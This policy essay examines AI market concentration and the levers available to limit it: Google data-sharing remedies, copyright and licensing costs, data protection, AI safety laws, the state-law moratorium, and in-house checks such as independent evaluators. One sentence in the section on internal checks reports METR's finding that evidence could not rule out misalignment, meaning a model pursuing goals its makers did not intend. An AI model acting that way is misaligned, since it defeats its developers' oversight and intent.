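Data sharing is closer to dispersal than privacy law is, because it lets more organizations use the data. Suppose Google handles 90 of every 100 searches and a rival handles 3, so Google has 30 times as many search records to learn from. If a privacy law makes both delete half of their records, Google still has 30 times as many. If Google instead has to share its records, but half are too sensitive to hand over, the rival gets 45 and has 48 in all, so Google has less than twice as many. But Google still handles 90 of every 100 searches, and that changes only if the rival builds something better and people switch to it.

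The result depends heavily on which half Google removes. A rival can easily tell what people want when they search for the weather, so it mainly needs the rare searches, which are also the most likely to identify someone. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that Google's first offer left out between 90 and 100 percent of unique searches. Under the new rules, Google must remove searches that contain rare terms such as full names and passwords. Each remaining user must also be in a group of at least 1,000 with the same location, type of device and language. Recipients may not combine the data with other files, which rules out the record linkage that Richard Ruggles wanted.

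Google objects that the order would "force us to share people's private search history without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). In 1966, privacy was an argument against putting everyone's records in one place, but here the company that already has the largest collection is using it to oppose sharing. The worry is still reasonable, and Mehta also thought the American data would probably contain sensitive information about individuals even after safeguards. The search company DuckDuckGo complains that recipients of the data have to pass outside audits, while nobody outside Google checks the figures it reports for its costs and filtering (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*).

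The American remedy has moved slowly. In May 2026, Mehta refused to suspend the data sharing during Google's appeal because the sharing was "still months away" (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). The US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026), filed two weeks later, shows the parties still arguing over how much of an applicant's confidential information Google's lawyers could see. Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as soon as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), more than six years after the government sued.

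Judges have been unwilling to go further and break Google up. In September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to make it sell any of its advertising technology business, though she had found that it ran part of that business illegally. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) argues that the judges in the two Google cases recognized that the company had broken the law but left it able to do so again. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

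Mehta also found that the market for generative AI was "highly competitive," citing new entrants, plentiful capital and constant changes in which model was best. But he recorded OpenAI's estimate that it had about 85 percent of the American market in December 2024. That share alone would give a Herfindahl score of more than 7,200, four times the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Both descriptions can be accurate because competition law is concerned with whether rivals have a fair chance, which they can have even when one company has most of the customers.

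### Copyright and the price of training data

An author can stop a company from copying a book unless the copying is *fair use*. American judges decide this by weighing why the company copied the work, what kind of work it is, how much the company took, and how the copying affects the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco applied this test to AI training, in rulings that do not bind other judges. William Alsup held that Anthropic could train models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence, but he thought training would often be illegal if the model was then used to flood the market with competing works.

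Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. It could afford the payment because it raised $13 billion from investors in the same month that a judge gave the deal preliminary approval. At the same rate, a start-up with $100 million could pay for about 33,000 books before it ran out of money.

Licenses can have the same effect. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year. For a company with a billion users, that is 5 cents per user each year. A newcomer with a million users would have to pay $50 per user for the same license.

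Publishers could charge small developers less, and Alsup's ruling gives developers a cheaper source of books. If buying and scanning a used book costs $20, 480,000 of them would cost less than $10 million. But there is no second-hand market for a social network's posts. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that in about a year, websites had restricted AI crawlers from more than a quarter of the material from the most important sources in one widely used training collection. A developer that copied those sites earlier still has the text. So, except for books, the cost of training data probably favors the companies that are largest or started first. Copyright law may still be right to require payment, but the payments go to authors and publishers and don't help rival developers.

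### Data protection in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis to train a model on personal data. Most rely on "legitimate interests," for which they must show that the purpose is lawful, the data are necessary for it, and people's rights do not outweigh it. In May 2025, a court in Cologne let Meta train on the public posts of adult users who had not objected. The test can favor a company with a social network, since Meta already had the posts and a way to notify the people who wrote them, while a rival would have had to get the posts from Meta.

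Regulators can act quickly. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. OpenAI restored access after changing its privacy notices and giving people a way to object to the use of their data for training.

The best evidence on how privacy rules affect concentration comes from websites rather than AI. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 sites when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. The sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent for European visitors, but they tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising. Privacy rules can therefore help large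 companies even when nobody intends it.

### Laws about AI itself

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety plan, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who work on the risk of such incidents if they report a serious danger. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

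New York's RAISE Act was stronger at first. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, which relies on disclosure. The act will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

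The EU AI Act imposes similar duties but gives officials more power. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer than 10^26, so they may not require a separate report in California. The European Commission can fine a developer 3 percent of its worldwide sales and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. A public body can therefore refuse a frontier model, but only after the developer has built it and only on grounds of risk or noncompliance.

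None of these laws limits how much of the AI market one company may have. The American ones put most of the burden on large developers, so they should not add much to concentration. They also produce the kind of information that Senator Long's survey did, and later laws could build on that information.

### The vote of 99 to 1 and what followed

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version threatened states with the loss of federal broadband money instead. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, and so did 17 Republican governors. Republican Senators Ted Cruz of Texas, the measure's main sponsor, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten it to five years, but Blackburn withdrew her support a day later. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the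 measure from the bill.

The moratorium's defeat is the closest recent parallel to 1966. Some opponents wanted to protect children, while others wanted to protect musicians from imitation or states from federal control. As with the Center, they only had to agree on stopping a proposal. The margin makes them look stronger than they were, because Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted with them once it was clearly going to lose. Stopping the Center kept the records scattered, but the moratorium's defeat left the AI companies unchanged and preserved the states' power to regulate them later.

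The White House then tried to act without Congress. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to cancel a state law. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue, but overriding a state law takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

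The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices. The Budget Bureau had also made concessions to Gallagher before he had won anything. In Colorado, however, the pressure came from the federal government and worked against a limit on companies.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for audits of the leading developers twice a year. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would override state laws in only three areas: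 risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan called for a "floor," under which states could keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026), so a complete ban on state laws looks unlikely to pass soon. Trump can still veto a bill he considers too strict.

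### Checks inside the companies

Companies have also set up their own checks. When Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026 to sell shares to the public, it described a trust that elects most of its board and whose trustees may not directly own its stock. The trust's power over the board has no end date, though it can be amended. Fortune reported that month, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, that a holding company belonging to the seven founders would have 50.1 percent of the votes on almost everything else. The founders' control may help Anthropic resist investors who want it to take more risks, but it also puts a frontier developer in the hands of very few people. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

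Anthropic announced the same month, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. OpenAI followed in November with four organizations, including METR. Their reports can be critical of the companies. METR wrote in October that Anthropic's evidence was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," the danger that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. But METR can only publish its findings, whereas a bank examiner works for an agency that can punish or close the bank.

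Employees can sometimes do more. In 2018, thousands of Google workers protested against a contract to analyze drone video for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies took over the work. Employees can also use their power to overrule a board that is supposed to supervise the chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days.

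| | Can they publish? | Can they refuse? | Who can overrule them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Baran and other expert witnesses, 1966 | Yes, in public testimony | No | Officials could ignore their advice |
| Census Bureau officials, 1960s | When Congress asked, or through their superiors | Partly, by not cooperating | The president and the Commerce secretary |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, with narrow redactions | No | Anthropic can ignore its advice |
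| Assessors at OpenAI | Yes, with redactions and possible delays | No | OpenAI can ignore their advice |
| Anthropic's trust | Not its main role | Yes, by electing new directors | Whoever can amend its powers |
| AI company staff | Partly; confidentiality rules limit them | Yes, if enough of them act together | Managers can replace a few, but not most |

Baran could learn much less about the planned Center than METR can learn about Anthropic, partly because the Center did not exist. But he spoke to a committee that could get concessions from the Budget Bureau. METR's findings would have similar influence if a regulator, a court or a large customer acted on them.

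### How the levers compare

The table ranks each lever from 1 (strongest or fastest) to 7. The ranks are rough judgments based on results so far. The rows run from most to least useful for limiting concentration.

| Lever | Legal force | Speed | Effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control | 2 | 2 | 1: stops some increases |
| Digital Markets Act | 3 | 6 | 2: spreads data and access to users |
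| Monopoly lawsuits | 1 | 7 | 3: spreads some data; break-ups refused |
| AI safety laws | 6 | 4 | 4: little |
| Checks inside companies | 7 | 1 | 5: little; may entrench founders |
| Data protection | 4 | 3 | 6: may favor companies with their own users |
| Copyright | 5 | 5 | 7: probably favors the largest and earliest |

Monopoly lawsuits rank first in legal force because a judge can break up a company, although neither judge in the Google cases has done so. Merger control does well in every column, but it applies only when companies combine. It could not have stopped OpenAI or Google from growing by building models and renting or buying chips, which is how most of the current concentration in frontier AI came about.

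### The industry's objections

Google argues on appeal that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). That is roughly the law, but Mehta found that the exclusive contracts were not competition on the merits. If the appeals court disagrees with him, the American order to share data will probably be overturned along with the verdict. The European order would remain, because it is based on Google's size and position.

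Google also complains that it would have to help OpenAI and risk exposing trade secrets it could never get back, according to The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). The point about OpenAI is a good one, because Google leads in search but OpenAI led by a long way in chatbots. Giving OpenAI Google's data could therefore reduce concentration in search and increase it in chatbots. The European ban on using the data to train general-purpose models reduces this risk. An American court could reduce it further by giving smaller companies more of the data, though Mehta named OpenAI as a company that should have no trouble qualifying every year.

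AI companies say that fifty different state laws would be hardest on small developers, which can't afford the lawyers needed to comply with them all. This is a fair criticism of laws like Colorado's first one, which covered ordinary businesses that use AI to make decisions about people. It is a much weaker criticism of SB 53, because a company with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from most of the law's duties. A single federal standard would also address this concern, and it could be strict.

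The companies' supporters warn that limits on American developers will help Chinese ones. A break-up could do so if it left no American company with enough compute to train a frontier model. The warning is less convincing as an argument against blocking a merger, since both companies keep everything they had, or against making Google share its search data, since Google can still use the data after handing over a copy.
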